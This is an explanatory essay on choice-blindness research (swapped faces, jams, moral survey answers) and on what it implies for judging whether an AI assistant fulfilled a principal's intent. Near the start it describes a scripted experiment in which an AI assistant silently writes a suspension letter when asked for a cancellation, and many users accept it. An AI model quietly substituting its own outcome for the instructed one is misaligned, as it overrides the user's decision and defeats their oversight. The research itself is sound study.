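# Choice blindness and people endorsing outcomes they never chose

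## Choices, intentions and endorsement after the fact

Choice blindness is the finding in experimental psychology that people who choose one thing and receive another often accept what they receive and explain why they chose it. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues at Lund University in Sweden described the effect in 2005, after an experiment in which they secretly swapped photographs that people had just picked. Researchers dispute whether these people truly fail to notice the swap, so it is safer to use the term to mean only what an observer can record, which is that a person accepts, without objecting, an outcome other than the one they chose. The effect matters wherever someone's approval of a result is treated as evidence that it is what they originally wanted, such as when a person gives an AI assistant an instruction and then reviews its work.

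An experiment by Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, supplies a case. A participant plays an investor who has put $10,000 into a startup. The startup's lead backer pulls out most of a promised sum. The participant decides on a full withdrawal, signs a statement giving the reason, and tells an AI assistant to write the cancellation letter. The assistant comes back with a letter that suspends the investment and keeps it pending. The whole text stands in the chat window, and nothing marks it as different from the request. The participant sends it. When a questionnaire then asks what they finally intend, cancellation or suspension, the participant answers suspension. Of the 60 people who received this letter, 34 did just that. (Yang had scripted the assistant's replies in advance, and the money was imaginary.)

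A participant's approval doesn't by itself show whether the assistant did its job, because it could have at least three explanations. The letter may do what the participant wanted before reading it. The signed withdrawal makes that hard to believe here, but in ordinary use nobody signs anything, and most onlookers would assume that the letter matched the participant's intention. The participant may instead have changed their mind, because reading the letter or having a few more minutes to think made suspension look better than withdrawal. This is plausible, since some participants in the same experiment moved to suspension even though the assistant had written exactly the cancellation letter they asked for. Or the participant may not have noticed the difference, and may be working out what they intended from the letter in front of them.

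Yang's question about final intent came after sending, so the data do not show whether participants noticed the altered decision beforehand, accepted it without making a separate decision, or reconstructed their intention later. All three explanations assume that the approval was sincere, but a person can see that a letter is wrong and let it pass out of politeness or hurry. The main dispute about choice blindness is how many people do this.

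Four terms help distinguish the possibilities. The *principal* is the person who instructs an AI system and for whom it acts. The principal's *prior intention* is what they wanted before seeing the outcome, as far as they had settled it. *Intent fulfilment* is the match between the outcome and that intention. *Endorsement* means accepting an outcome, after seeing it, as what one chose or meant, either in words ("yes, that's it") or by an action, as when the investor presses send. *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) uses the verb "endorse" in much this way to describe participants who fail to notice a mismatch and also endorse the opposite of what they chose.

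The qualification "as far as they had settled it" matters because most instructions leave a good deal open. The investor had settled on leaving, but probably not on whether the letter should thank the founders, or how warmly. They had no earlier wish on such points for the letter to match, so approving the wording is closer to making a decision than to reporting one. An endorsement can therefore usually be mistaken about only some of the matters it covers.

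### Intent alignment and asking the principal

Paul Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), an influential account of what it would take to make AI safe, calls an AI aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano used the more specific name *intent alignment* for this property. The definition concerns motives, not knowledge or skill, so an AI can misunderstand an instruction or overlook a side effect and still count as aligned, like a human assistant doing their honest best. Christiano gives the example of an AI that goes to buy apples because it believes its operator likes them, when the operator really prefers oranges. In the terms above, this is intent alignment without intent fulfilment. A system with no concern for the operator can also produce the right result by luck. An endorsement is therefore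 at best direct evidence of fulfilment, and inferring the system's motives from it takes a further step.

A related proposal is to make following instructions the AI's goal. Seth Herd (2025) argues in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* that developers already train mainly for this in practice, and will probably keep doing so up to the first artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. Herd thinks instruction-following is an easier target than human values as a whole. It also lets an operator give the standing order "do what I mean and check", under which the system predicts the likely results of a major request before acting on it.

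People drawn to these ideas might expect verification to be the simple part because, unlike developers who aim at human values in general, developers who aim at what one person wants can show that person the letter and ask whether it is right. Christiano includes some asking in his definition of alignment. An aligned system would decide whether to ask the operator about apples and oranges by weighing how much the matter means to the operator, how sure the system already is, and how annoying the interruption would be.

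Neither Christiano nor Herd claims that approving an outcome afterwards proves it was what the person wanted. Christiano finds the phrase "what H wants", where H is the human operator, even more problematic than the word "trying", and counts clarifying it as part of the unsolved problem. Herd warns that the approach makes safety depend on humans, who are notoriously unreliable and may give foolish, careless or malicious instructions. The choice blindness experiments raise a different worry, that even a careful and well-meaning principal may be a poor judge of whether they got what they asked for.

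Asking the principal works only if they still have the prior intention available, compare the outcome with it, and report the result. Cognitive scientists have often assumed that the mind routinely makes this comparison. Johansson's doctoral thesis, *Choice Blindness* (2006), gives the example of a flow chart of goal-directed behaviour published by Brown and Pluck (2000). In the chart, prior intentions drive the action, and a "comparator" checks the outcome against a representation of the goal and sends back a signal to continue or stop. If people work this way, they should notice when an outcome is wrong, and somebody who reaches for a beer and ends up holding a glass of milk does notice.

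The flow chart does not easily explain why people accept a photograph they rejected seconds earlier. The comparator may have failed to run, or it may check only the movement (the hand went to the right-hand card, as planned) and not the face. Johansson leans towards a more radical answer, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that the box holds no well-specified intention to begin with. On this view, some process in the brain leads to a choice, and the "intention" is people's later interpretation of their own behaviour. They interpret it much as they would a stranger's, reasoning for example that they took this card, so they must have wanted it. Johansson concedes that the experiments cannot prove this, and that people can consciously weigh up reasons and remember some of what they told themselves. The concession matters for AI work because a principal who has typed out an instruction,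 unlike a person pointing at one of two faces, has put at least part of the intention into words and can reread them.

### Missed changes and mistaken reasons

The choice-blindness experiments build on two older bodies of research. One concerns *change blindness*, the failure to notice a change in a scene, sometimes a large one, typically when something briefly interrupts the view. In-Mind's *It's your choice!*, a popular account, explains this failure by attention. People attend to whatever matters for their current needs and goals and hold only a crude, incomplete picture of the rest, so they can miss changes in it.

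If people lose track of what is unimportant to them, as that explanation holds, they should keep track of what they have just chosen. Johansson, Hall and Sikström (2008), in *From Change Blindness to Choice Blindness*, observed that very few experiments had looked at how much the changing object mattered to the viewer, and they used choice to test this.

The other body of research concerns the reasons people give for their choices. *Confabulation* means sincerely giving reasons that cannot be the real ones. In neurology, patients with a split brain or with Korsakoff's syndrome (a memory disorder) may explain their behaviour in ways that plainly do not fit the world around them, and an observer can check those explanations against the facts. Confabulation is harder to identify in healthy people because their explanations sound plausible. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) point out in *How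 something can be said about telling more than we can know* that it is hard even to say what a genuine report from a healthy person would look like, which leaves nothing to compare a suspect report with.

The classic attempt to show that healthy people do this is *Telling More Than We Can Know*, by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977). In their best-known study, they set out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passersby, under the guise of a consumer survey, which pair was of the best quality. People favoured the pairs towards the right, and preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and virtually everyone denied that it might have played a part when the interviewers asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson had found the effect by accident while trying, without success, to influence shoppers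 with smells. They were not sure what caused it, but guessed that shoppers tend to hold off on the first items in favour of later ones.

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people asked for their reasons rely on a plausible theory of why someone would choose a pair of stockings, rather than looking inward. That theory doesn't include the position of the stockings, which had influenced the choices. Another of their studies gives clearer support. Students read a harrowing passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact they reported, yet 86 per cent of those who had read it said it had heightened the impact. Students who had not read it predicted the same effect, so the readers' accounts of their own reactions were about as accurate as guesses.

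Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position because admitting it would have made them look silly. They also acknowledged that when a factor is only one of several causes, a person who names another may be right that it mattered more.

A more basic limit is that the four-to-one ratio shows that position swayed some of the shoppers but not which ones, so it cannot establish that any single explanation was false. If position had made no difference, about 13 of the 52 shoppers would have picked the rightmost pair by chance. Some of those who picked it would therefore presumably have picked it wherever it lay, perhaps because that pair did feel softer to them. A shopper like this who says "this one felt softer" is telling the truth about the choice, even though the stockings are all the same. Johansson makes this criticism, following several earlier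 critics, and extends it to most of the studies in the 1977 article.

In another of those studies, Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise word pairs such as "ocean-moon", and later asked them to name, for example, a detergent. Learning the pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10 to 20 per cent on average. On that average, half of the students who gave the expected word after learning the pair would have given it anyway. A student who explained "My mother uses Tide" may well have belonged to that half. When the experimenters asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably influenced them. But for some target words nobody reported an influence, and for others far more students reported one than the pairs had probably affected, up to 244 per cent of the estimated number. That estimate came from subtracting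 one group's results from another's, so nobody could check it for individual students.

Nisbett and Wilson also proposed that later researchers test whether people explain their own behaviour any better than observers who have only heard the situation described. According to Johansson and colleagues, that line of work stopped in the 1980s because too many things besides introspection can make the two sets of explanations agree or differ. The stockings study is still disputed. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophy article, objects that the stockings' position is a cause of the decision, whereas introspection, if it reveals anything, reveals the deciding itself. On that view, the shoppers could not have observed what the experimenters asked them about.

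The objection has some force, and it points to a second difference between the stockings and the letter. The shoppers knew which pair they had chosen but had trouble telling why. A principal who approves a letter is answering a question about what they wanted, and people could be very bad at identifying the causes of their choices and still know very well what they chose.

Swapping one person's choice closes both gaps. The experimenter asks someone to pick one of two things, records the pick, and secretly hands over the other, as the Lund group did with photographs of faces. The experimenter then knows what this person chose on this occasion, without having to know what caused the choice. If the person accepts the wrong face and says they chose it for the earrings, but only the rejected face has earrings, then the earrings cannot have decided the choice. A vaguer reason, such as nice eyes,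 may fit both faces, so it doesn't show that the person's explanation is wrong. Their acceptance is still informative, because they cannot be approving the face on the grounds that it is the one they picked. They may still have changed their mind or failed to notice the difference.

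## The swapped photographs and the reasons people gave

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues told 120 people that they were taking part in a study of choice and facial attractiveness. Each participant looked at 15 pairs of greyscale photographs of women's faces and pointed to the more attractive face in each pair. After six of the choices, the experimenter appeared to hand over the chosen photograph and asked the participant why they had chosen it. On three of the six, always the seventh, tenth and fourteenth pairs, the participant received the rejected photograph instead. These were the *swap trials*, and the other three served as a comparison.

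A professional magician, Peter Rosengren, helped to develop the trick, which Johansson describes in the thesis. The experimenter held up two cards in each hand, with a second card, showing the opposite face, concealed behind each visible one. Once the participant had pointed, the experimenter laid the cards face down and slid only the concealed card across the table. The card that the participant had been looking at stayed behind, but its black back matched the black table cover, and the experimenter's sleeve hid it and then swept it into a compartment at the end of the table. The participant picked up a card that had come from the side they had pointed to, after about two seconds in which no face was visible. (Card magicians usually have the opposite worry, since a trick falls flat if the audience forgets which card it was.)

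The researchers varied how long each group could look at the pairs and how alike the two faces in the swapped pairs were. Participants had two seconds, five seconds, or as long as they liked to look at each pair. Independent raters had scored the similarity of the faces from 1 (very dissimilar) to 10 (very similar), and participants got a set of swapped pairs that averaged either 5.7 or 3.4.

### How many swaps people caught

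Two participants saw through the trick because the experimenter performed it badly, and excluding them left 118 people and 354 swap trials. On 46 of these trials, or 13 per cent, the participant gave some sign at the time that something had gone wrong with the choice. Johansson and colleagues counted this as *concurrent detection* even if the participant didn't say that someone had switched the photographs. Even people given unlimited time to choose between dissimilar faces caught no more than 27 per cent of the swaps in this way.

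An interview followed. The researchers asked what participants thought of the experiment, whether they had found anything odd about it, and whether they had noticed anything strange about the pictures. They then revealed the trick, and anyone who now reported having noticed something like it went through their photographs and picked out the ones they suspected. A correct pick counted as *retrospective detection*. The researchers also counted correct picks by people who had wrongly suspected other photographs as well, in case some participants were underreporting what they had seen. All forms of detection together came to 26 per cent of the swaps. (This is lower than the 27 per cent above because it covers every condition, whereas the 27 per cent comes from the easiest one.)

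All but one of the retrospective detections came in response to questions asked after the one about whether anything had seemed odd. People who spoke up only after hearing about the swaps may have noticed them at the time, or may have worked it out in hindsight. Others may have noticed and never admitted it, a possibility that *Restoring sight in choice blindness* examines by measuring people's pupils. Before revealing the trick, the researchers asked people who had voiced no suspicion to imagine an experiment with secret swaps. Of the participants who never detected a swap, 84 per cent believed they would have noticed.

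Johansson and colleagues think that even 26 per cent is too high, because somebody who catches one swap becomes suspicious and starts looking for more. So they also calculated the rates without the trials that followed each participant's first detection. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, give the corrected figures as 8.2 per cent for concurrent detection and 20.4 per cent for all forms of detection combined.

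The reason for the correction is sound, but the correction can lower the detection rate even when nobody becomes suspicious. Suppose 100 people face three swaps each, and 20 notice every swap while 80 notice none. They catch 60 swaps out of 300, or 20 per cent. Discarding each person's trials after their first detection leaves 20 detections out of 260, or under 8 per cent, because the observant people now contribute one trial each and everyone else contributes three. The true rate for unsuspecting people probably lies between the corrected and uncorrected figures.

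The detection rate also depends on whether one counts swaps or people. In a preliminary study by the same group, 22 participants chose between faces on a computer screen, and each saw five swaps. They detected 32 per cent of the swaps (20 per cent after the correction), but 13 of the 22 participants (59 per cent) detected at least one.

In the main experiment, according to Petitmengin and colleagues, people caught 20 per cent of the swaps in one way or another when they had two or five seconds to look, and 36 per cent when they could look for as long as they liked. The similarity of the faces made no detectable difference. The researchers found it hard to imagine how anyone could confuse the dissimilar faces, and had no doubt that most participants would have spotted the swaps immediately if asked to look for them. Failure to look at the pictures is also an unlikely explanation, since eye-tracking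 in another of the preliminary studies confirmed that people looked at them both before and after choosing. The experiment is therefore much more informative about what people check when they have no reason to expect an error than about what they are able to see.

### What they said about the wrong face

Before the first experiment, the researchers expected people to hesitate, say less or sound unsure when justifying a choice they had never made. Johansson and four colleagues later recalled that they had predicted "huge differences" between the reasons people gave on swap trials and on ordinary ones.

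The researchers found almost no difference between the reasons people gave for swapped photographs and the reasons they gave for photographs they had chosen. Raters who did not know which trials were which scored each explanation from 1 to 5 for emotional engagement, detail and certainty, and the scores did not differ between the two kinds of trial. Average scores were close to the middle of the scale (3.5, 3.1 and 3.3), so the lack of a difference was not due to everyone being uninterested. People also laughed, used the past tense and gave no reason at all about as often on both kinds of trial, and there was no reliable difference in the length of their explanations, measured in characters. The one exception was that participants questioned their own motives more often on swap trials, though only in about 5 per cent of those explanations.

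These comparisons warrant some caution because the explanations were short, which left little room for differences to show. They averaged 33 characters on ordinary trials and 38 on swap trials, about the length of "She had nicer eyes than the other one."

The raters also compared what people said with the two photographs, looking for features that only one of the faces had. The researchers accepted a match only when all the raters agreed on it. Johansson's thesis reproduces the full breakdown for the swap trials.

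| Category | Share of explanations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specific confabulation (a feature only the substituted face had) | 13.3% | "I like earrings!" |
| Detailed confabulation | 17.3% | She looks like an aunt of mine |
| Emotional confabulation | 9.3% | "she looks very hot in this picture" |
| Simple confabulation | 10.8% | "a nice shape of the face" |
| Relational confabulation | 21.3% | She had more personality |
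| Uncertainty | 11.6% | "I don't know" |
| Dynamic report (questioning one's own choice) | 5.2% | "She looks very masculine!" |
| Original choice (a feature only the chosen face had) | 11.2% | "Because she was smiling" |

The man who said he liked earrings had picked a woman who wore none. The woman who said "Because she was smiling" was holding a photograph of a solemn face, so she must have been describing the one she had originally picked.

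Only the explanations in these two categories, about a quarter of the total, clearly refer to one face rather than the other. The researchers also label four other categories, another 59 per cent of explanations, as confabulation because the participants were responding to a face they had not chosen. That label may often be right, but these remarks could fit either face. Therefore, 13.3 per cent is a minimum for how often people gave reasons that could not have been their real ones.

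The experiment doesn't provide a matching maximum. Johansson and colleagues treat the remark about the smile as unquestionably truthful. It is good evidence that the woman remembered the face, but it doesn't establish that she chose the face because of the smile. Similarly, the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's stockings study could name the texture of the fabric even though it hadn't determined their choice. She may have chosen the face for some other reason and then mentioned the most obvious pleasant thing about it.

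These explanations are poor evidence of which face a person chose. People talked about the rejected face as confidently as the chosen one, so a listener who heard only the explanation could hardly have told which photograph the speaker was holding. Likewise, a principal's fluent explanation of why a letter is right may be little evidence that it is the letter they asked for.

The results don't show that the participants had no preference or would have accepted any face. Many of their preferences were probably mild, though, because the researchers had roughly matched the photographs in each pair for attractiveness, among other things, and the choice had no consequences. Johansson argues that judging faces, unlike choosing between identical stockings, is a natural task on which many people hold strong opinions. That is true of faces in general, but it doesn't show that the participants felt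 strongly about these pairs.

### Whether ordinary reasons are made up too

Johansson and colleagues also raise what they call a radical reading. If people explain a choice they did not make as easily as one they did, and in the same style, perhaps they are making up their reasons in both cases. Confabulation would then be the norm, and anyone who thought a particular reason was truthful would have to argue that it was.

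The timing of the explanations gives this some support. Critics had objected that in most of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, participants explained themselves minutes or hours later and might have forgotten their reasons. The psychologist Anders Ericsson, whom Johansson quotes, holds that people can accurately recall their thoughts immediately after a task that takes less than about five to ten seconds. Participants in the photograph experiment explained themselves within seconds, and they knew in advance that the experimenter would sometimes ask. By Ericsson's standard their explanations should have been accurate, but some plainly were not.

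The main support for the radical reading, though, is the similarity between the two sets of explanations, which the group examined more closely in the 2006 follow-up. Johansson and four colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 new participants and encouraged some to keep talking for up to a minute, which raised the average explanation from 20 words to 97. They then compared 391 explanations on about thirty measures, including pauses, hedges such as "perhaps", word length, tense and the use of "I".

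Two measures differed between ordinary and swap trials, and only in the long explanations. Nouns made up 8.9 per cent of the words on ordinary trials and 7.8 per cent on swap trials, and positive adjectives 4.7 and 3.7 per cent. With so many measures, two differences of this size could easily arise by chance, and neither appeared when the researchers checked the explanations from 2005. They also tried latent semantic analysis, a statistical method that treats words as similar in meaning when they tend to occur in the same contexts. It did not separate swap trials from ordinary ones, but it did separate men's explanations from women's, so it was sensitive enough to find some real differences.

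The researchers acknowledge that failing to find a difference cannot prove that none exists. But even if the two sets of explanations were identical in style, the radical reading would not follow, because statements with different origins can sound the same. The researchers discuss the example of deliberate lies. Untrained observers detect them no better than chance, and software that judges by wording alone is right only about 60 to 65 per cent of the time, but nobody concludes from this that honest people are lying. Similarly, someone who liked a face for its eyes and someone inventing a reason for liking it will both talk about eyes, because there are only so many things to say about a face.

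Testing the radical reading directly would require checking the reasons people give on ordinary trials, which the swap doesn't make possible. On an ordinary trial, participants are holding the photograph they chose, so a remark about earrings could come from remembering what attracted them or from finding a plausible reason in the photograph.

Confabulation may also depend on the decision. Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021), in *People confabulate with high confidence*, connect confident confabulation with decisions that have only weak internal support. If so, evidence from mildly preferred faces may generalize poorly to choices that a person has firm grounds for.

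Petitmengin and colleagues tried to help people remember how they had chosen. They repeated the experiment with the photographs from the 2006 follow-up and gave participants as much time as they liked. They followed the original procedure on two of the three swap trials. On the other, the experimenter returned the photograph face down and first conducted an "elicitation interview", leading the person back to the moment of choosing, asking what they were seeing, hearing and feeling, and steering them away from general explanations and justifications. Participants detected the swap in 80 per cent of cases with this help, while their results without it resembled those of the Lund group.

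Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people are usually unaware of how they make decisions but can become aware of it with the right kind of effort. The detection rate supports a narrower claim, because to recognise that a photograph is the wrong one, a person has to remember which face they chose but doesn't have to know why. A long interview about a single choice may also make people more careful when the photograph appears. Still, the result makes it hard to believe that most participants had simply forgotten their original choice, since four out of five could use it to detect the swap when someone helped them recall it before they saw another face.

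### The comparator account

The missed swaps are hard to reconcile with the comparator in Brown and Pluck's flow chart, which checks outcomes against goals. The idea comes from research on movement. When someone reaches for a cup, the brain predicts how the movement should look and feel, compares the prediction with signals from the eyes and arm, and corrects the reach if the two disagree. There is good evidence that the brain makes such comparisons when controlling movement.

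Many researchers have extended the idea from movements to goals. Johansson points out that Brown and Pluck meant their model to cover everything from moving a single joint to pursuing happiness. Some theories use the same comparison to explain the *sense of agency*, the feeling of having caused something. According to these theories, people feel responsible for an outcome when it matches the one they intended.

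If participants had made this comparison, they should have objected to the wrong face, or at least hesitated. On 87 per cent of the swap trials, they showed no sign of doing either at the time.

Johansson and colleagues consider several explanations from research on change blindness that would let someone keep the comparator account. Participants may never have stored the faces in enough detail, or may have forgotten their choice during the two seconds while the card was face down. The second face may have overwritten the memory of the first. Participants may have remembered both faces but never compared them, or may have stored the first face in a form they could not consciously access. The researchers accept that any of these could be true, but think they all fit badly with popular theories of choice. If people choose a face for its looks, it would be strange for them not to store its looks,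 and intentions ought to last longer than two seconds if they guide actions.

The interview experiment helps to narrow the list. If most people can recognise the swap after recalling their choice, they probably had stored enough of the chosen face and had not forgotten it within two seconds. The likelier explanations are then that the new photograph displaced the memory before anyone used it, or that participants never made the comparison. The people who mentioned a smile while looking at a solemn face give some support to the second explanation, because a memory of the original was evidently still there. (The interview may itself have strengthened a faint memory, however, so this evidence is only suggestive.)

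The brain may also have checked only the movement, which always went as planned in the card version. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, separated the movement from the outcome. They showed 80 people 38 pairs of faces on a screen, each for three seconds, and then covered the faces with card backs. Participants moved a mouse cursor to where their preferred face had been, and a face reappeared there. They could then accept it or press a button marked "I actually prefer the other face".

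On some trials the computer exchanged the two faces while they were covered, which is the usual swap. On others it steered the cursor to the wrong side, where the unwanted face appeared. On the rest it did both, so the cursor went to the wrong side but the face the participant wanted appeared there. The table gives the share of trials on which people rejected the face they received.

| | Wanted face appeared | Unwanted face appeared |
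|---|---|---|
| Cursor went where the person aimed | 1.6% | 23% |
| Cursor veered to the other side | 59% | 73% |

When the cursor moved the wrong way but people still got the face they wanted, they rejected it in 59 per cent of cases, and Vogel and colleagues report that they did so with great confidence. If people judged an outcome by comparing it with what they had wanted, they should have accepted that face however it reached them. A cursor error raised rejections by 50 to 57 percentage points, while the wrong face raised them by only 14 to 21.

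Vogel and colleagues suggest that participants may have relied on a rule of thumb, roughly that a face can't be their choice if the cursor went to the wrong place. Checking an outcome against a goal may take deliberate effort, so people may often skip it and treat a smooth movement as a sign that they got what they wanted. This would explain why people so often accepted the swapped cards. But the face still made some difference, so we can't conclude that participants never compared it with what they had wanted. A modified comparator account could also explain the results. The brain might combine signals about the movement and the outcome, giving more weight to the movement signals because they are more precise.

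Earlier experiments had seemed to favour the original account. In one that Vogel and colleagues describe, Logan and Crump had skilled typists copy words while a computer secretly corrected some of their errors and inserted new ones. The typists took credit for the corrections and accepted blame for the insertions, but they slowed down only after mistakes they had typed themselves. Logan and Crump inferred that one process monitors the keystrokes while another makes sure that the person achieves the goal. Vogel and colleagues point out that typists copying a word know exactly what the result should be and that they should be checking it. People choosing between two faces have no such standard. In 2005, Johansson and colleagues drew no conclusion about the mechanism. They did not doubt that people can form detailed intentions, but they claimed that nobody should take such intentions for granted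 in everyday decisions.

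## When people notice a swap and when they do not

People may accept the wrong photograph because they hardly care which face they get. But researchers have since swapped things people know better or care about more, such as food, moral opinions and pensions. People notice some of these swaps more often than others, but still accept a large share.

### From jam to moral principles

For *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) ran a tasting stand in a supermarket in Lund, posing as quality-control consultants. Each of 180 shoppers compared two jams by taste and two teas by smell, and the researchers rigged one of the two comparisons. They had glued pairs of small containers bottom to bottom, with a lid at each end and a paper wrapper over the join, so that each jar held one jam at the top and the other at the bottom. While one experimenter asked the shopper to rate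 a sample, the other closed the jar and turned it over. When the shopper chose a favourite and tasted it again, they were given the jam they had rejected.

Shoppers objected at once to 14.4 per cent of the jam swaps and 13.8 per cent of the tea swaps. At the end, they said they had noticed another 6 or 7 per cent. The researchers also counted anyone who remarked that the sample was different the second time, for example stronger or sweeter, which brought the total to about a third for each product. This count is generous, since people can find a second spoonful sweeter and still believe it came from the same jar.

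Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, did the same with opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate, from 1 to 9, how much they agreed with 12 statements. About half rated general moral principles. The rest rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the law should forbid large-scale government surveillance of email and internet traffic as a means of fighting crime and terrorism.

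The survey took up two pages on a clipboard. Some of the statements on the first page were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper that covered reversed versions of them. When participants folded the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and stayed there. When they turned back to the first page, their pen marks were unchanged, but some of the statements now meant the opposite. Someone who had strongly agreed with forbidding surveillance now appeared to strongly agree with permitting it.

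The experimenter asked participants to read aloud and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed. To avoid misunderstandings, the experimenter also summed up each answer in a question ("so you do agree that...?"). The researchers left out neutral answers, which a reversal doesn't change, and trials on which the trick had failed. Participants corrected 47 per cent of the remaining reversals, mostly immediately. When they did, they usually assumed that they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale, and almost nobody suspected that the page had been altered. But 69 per cent of participants accepted at least one reversal.

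Many of the people who accepted a reversed answer also argued for it. Three raters read transcripts of the explanations, without knowing the original answers, and judged where on the scale each speaker stood. For the reversals that people had accepted, these judgements agreed fairly closely with the altered answers (a correlation of 0.71). Of all participants, 53 per cent argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. This is clearer evidence than most of the remarks about faces, because an argument for surveillance can't also be read as an argument for a ban. It doesn't show that these people had come to believe what they said, since most of us can find something to say for a position we think is ours.

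A smaller change can also get past people. In Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, 88 people, mostly psychology students, rated how sympathetic they found 20 faces on a ten-point scale. Two seconds after each rating, the computer showed the face again with the rating beside it. For ten of the faces, participants had to type a reason, and on three of those the computer had moved the rating by three points. They objected to 107 of the 264 altered ratings, or 40.5 per cent. (The paper's abstract gives 41 per cent as the share that people missed, but the results section makes clear that this is the share they caught.)

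McLaughlin and Somerville (2013), in *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, found that 100 people of mixed age and education caught no more than 37.2 per cent of all swaps in their pension choices. Outside the laboratory, at least, such choices matter more than choices of jam. In *I once was blind*, McKay, Hall and colleagues (2025) reversed people's answers to questions such as whether there is life after death and whether religion is a force for good. Across three studies, a substantial portion of participants endorsed and justified the reversed answers. *Choice Blindness in a Military Setting* (2026) extends this research to applied military contexts.

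### How different the options are

In the supermarket, shoppers caught more swaps between the least similar jams than between the most similar ones, and the same held for tea. But even when bitter grapefruit jam replaced cinnamon-apple, or a tea smelling of Pernod replaced mango, they caught no more than half the swaps by any measure. Perceived similarity did not explain the missed swaps. Shoppers who accepted the wrong sample found the two about as easy to tell apart as those who got the right one, with average ratings of 7.3 out of 10 for jam and 8.0 for tea.

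Similarity made no detectable difference in the original photograph experiment. Sauerland, Sagana and colleagues (2014) also found no effect in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*. They asked 87 German pupils aged 11 to 16 to choose between pictures of school equipment, and swapped the pupils' choice in one case, a pair of chairs. Some pupils saw chairs that independent raters had scored as very similar (8.1 out of 10), and others saw chairs rated much less similar (4.1). Only about nine of the 87 pupils objected at the time, which is too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

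*Restoring sight in choice blindness* puts the ability to tell the options apart first among the things that should help people detect a swap. That ability seems necessary, because nobody can notice a difference they can't perceive. Once people can tell the options apart, making them more different seems to help only sometimes. The supermarket results suggest that many people don't notice even a large difference, or notice it but are unwilling to say so.

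### Strong opinions and confident ones

In the moral survey, people were more likely to correct a reversal the more strongly they had agreed or disagreed with the original statement. Yet they missed 31.4 per cent of the reversals even when they had marked either end of the scale. Hall and colleagues point out that people with extreme opinions also faced larger changes, since reversing a 9 turns it into a 1, while reversing a 6 only turns it into a 4. These people might have noticed the size of the change rather than its conflict with a firm opinion.

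In a later experiment, reported in *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2019), Strandberg, Hall and colleagues had 118 people answer 12 political questions on a tablet by marking a line from 0 to 100. When participants went back over six of their answers, the tablet had moved three of the marks to a random point on the opposite side of the middle. Someone with an extreme opinion might find their mark just past the middle or at the far end, so the distance a mark moved depended only partly on how extreme the original answer was.

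Participants corrected 58.4 per cent of the altered answers. The distance of their original mark from the middle strongly predicted whether they corrected it. How far past the middle the tablet moved the mark had a much smaller and uncertain effect. If people were reacting only to the total distance the mark moved, both distances should have mattered about equally. People therefore seem somewhat more likely to notice a change to an extreme answer, perhaps because they thought about it more or remember it better.

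People's own ratings of how strongly they hold their opinions predict corrections less clearly. Participants in the moral survey who described their moral convictions as strong were no more likely to correct a reversal. Strandberg and colleagues asked participants how important each issue was and how confident they were in their view of it, and neither answer reliably predicted corrections. However, the estimate for confidence was in the expected direction, and a sample of 118 is too small to rule out a moderate effect.

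*Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2016 study by Sauerland and others in which people who were more confident in a decision detected more swaps. However, the studies don't all measure the same thing. Being sure that one face is nicer is different from having strong convictions in general, and only the first concerns the choice the experimenter is about to change.

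People's confidence afterwards is a poor guide to whether they received what they chose. In the supermarket, shoppers who had just accepted the wrong jam or tea were about as confident in their choice as shoppers who had received the right one, with average ratings around 8 out of 10 for both products.

### Choices that affect the person

People generally remember information better when it relates to them, so they might also be more likely to notice a swap when the choice concerns them. Sauerland and colleagues tested this by telling some pupils that the headmaster was planning changes to the school and would take their choices into account. Other pupils chose between the same objects with no mention of their school. The two groups objected to the swapped chair about equally often at the time (11.1 and 9.5 per cent).

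The two groups hardly differed in a later questionnaire either, but the overall detection rate rose to more than half. In the questionnaire, the researchers falsely told pupils that only some participants' choices had been manipulated, and asked whether they thought theirs had been and which pictures had changed. With only five pairs to choose from, some pupils could have guessed correctly, and others may have worked it out only when prompted.

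The researchers then tested 117 children aged 7 to 10, using toy animals and foods. For personal choices, they asked which of two toys the child liked better, and for impersonal ones, they asked which animal was faster or which food was sweeter. The table gives the percentage of swaps the children objected to at the time.

| | Personal question | Impersonal question |
|---|---|---|
| Younger children, plastic toys | 50.9 | 50.9 |
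| Older children, plastic toys | 62.9 | 51.6 |
| Younger children, erasers | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| Older children, erasers | 50.0 | 65.4 |

Two of these comparisons favour personal choices, one shows no difference, and one points the other way. The eraser groups were small, and each of their figures is uncertain by at least 15 percentage points in either direction. The questions also differ in more than relevance, because a child asked which animal is faster can check the answer against what they know about animals, while a child asked which they like has to remember or consult a preference. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether personal relevance matters, although a large and consistent benefit would probably have shown up.

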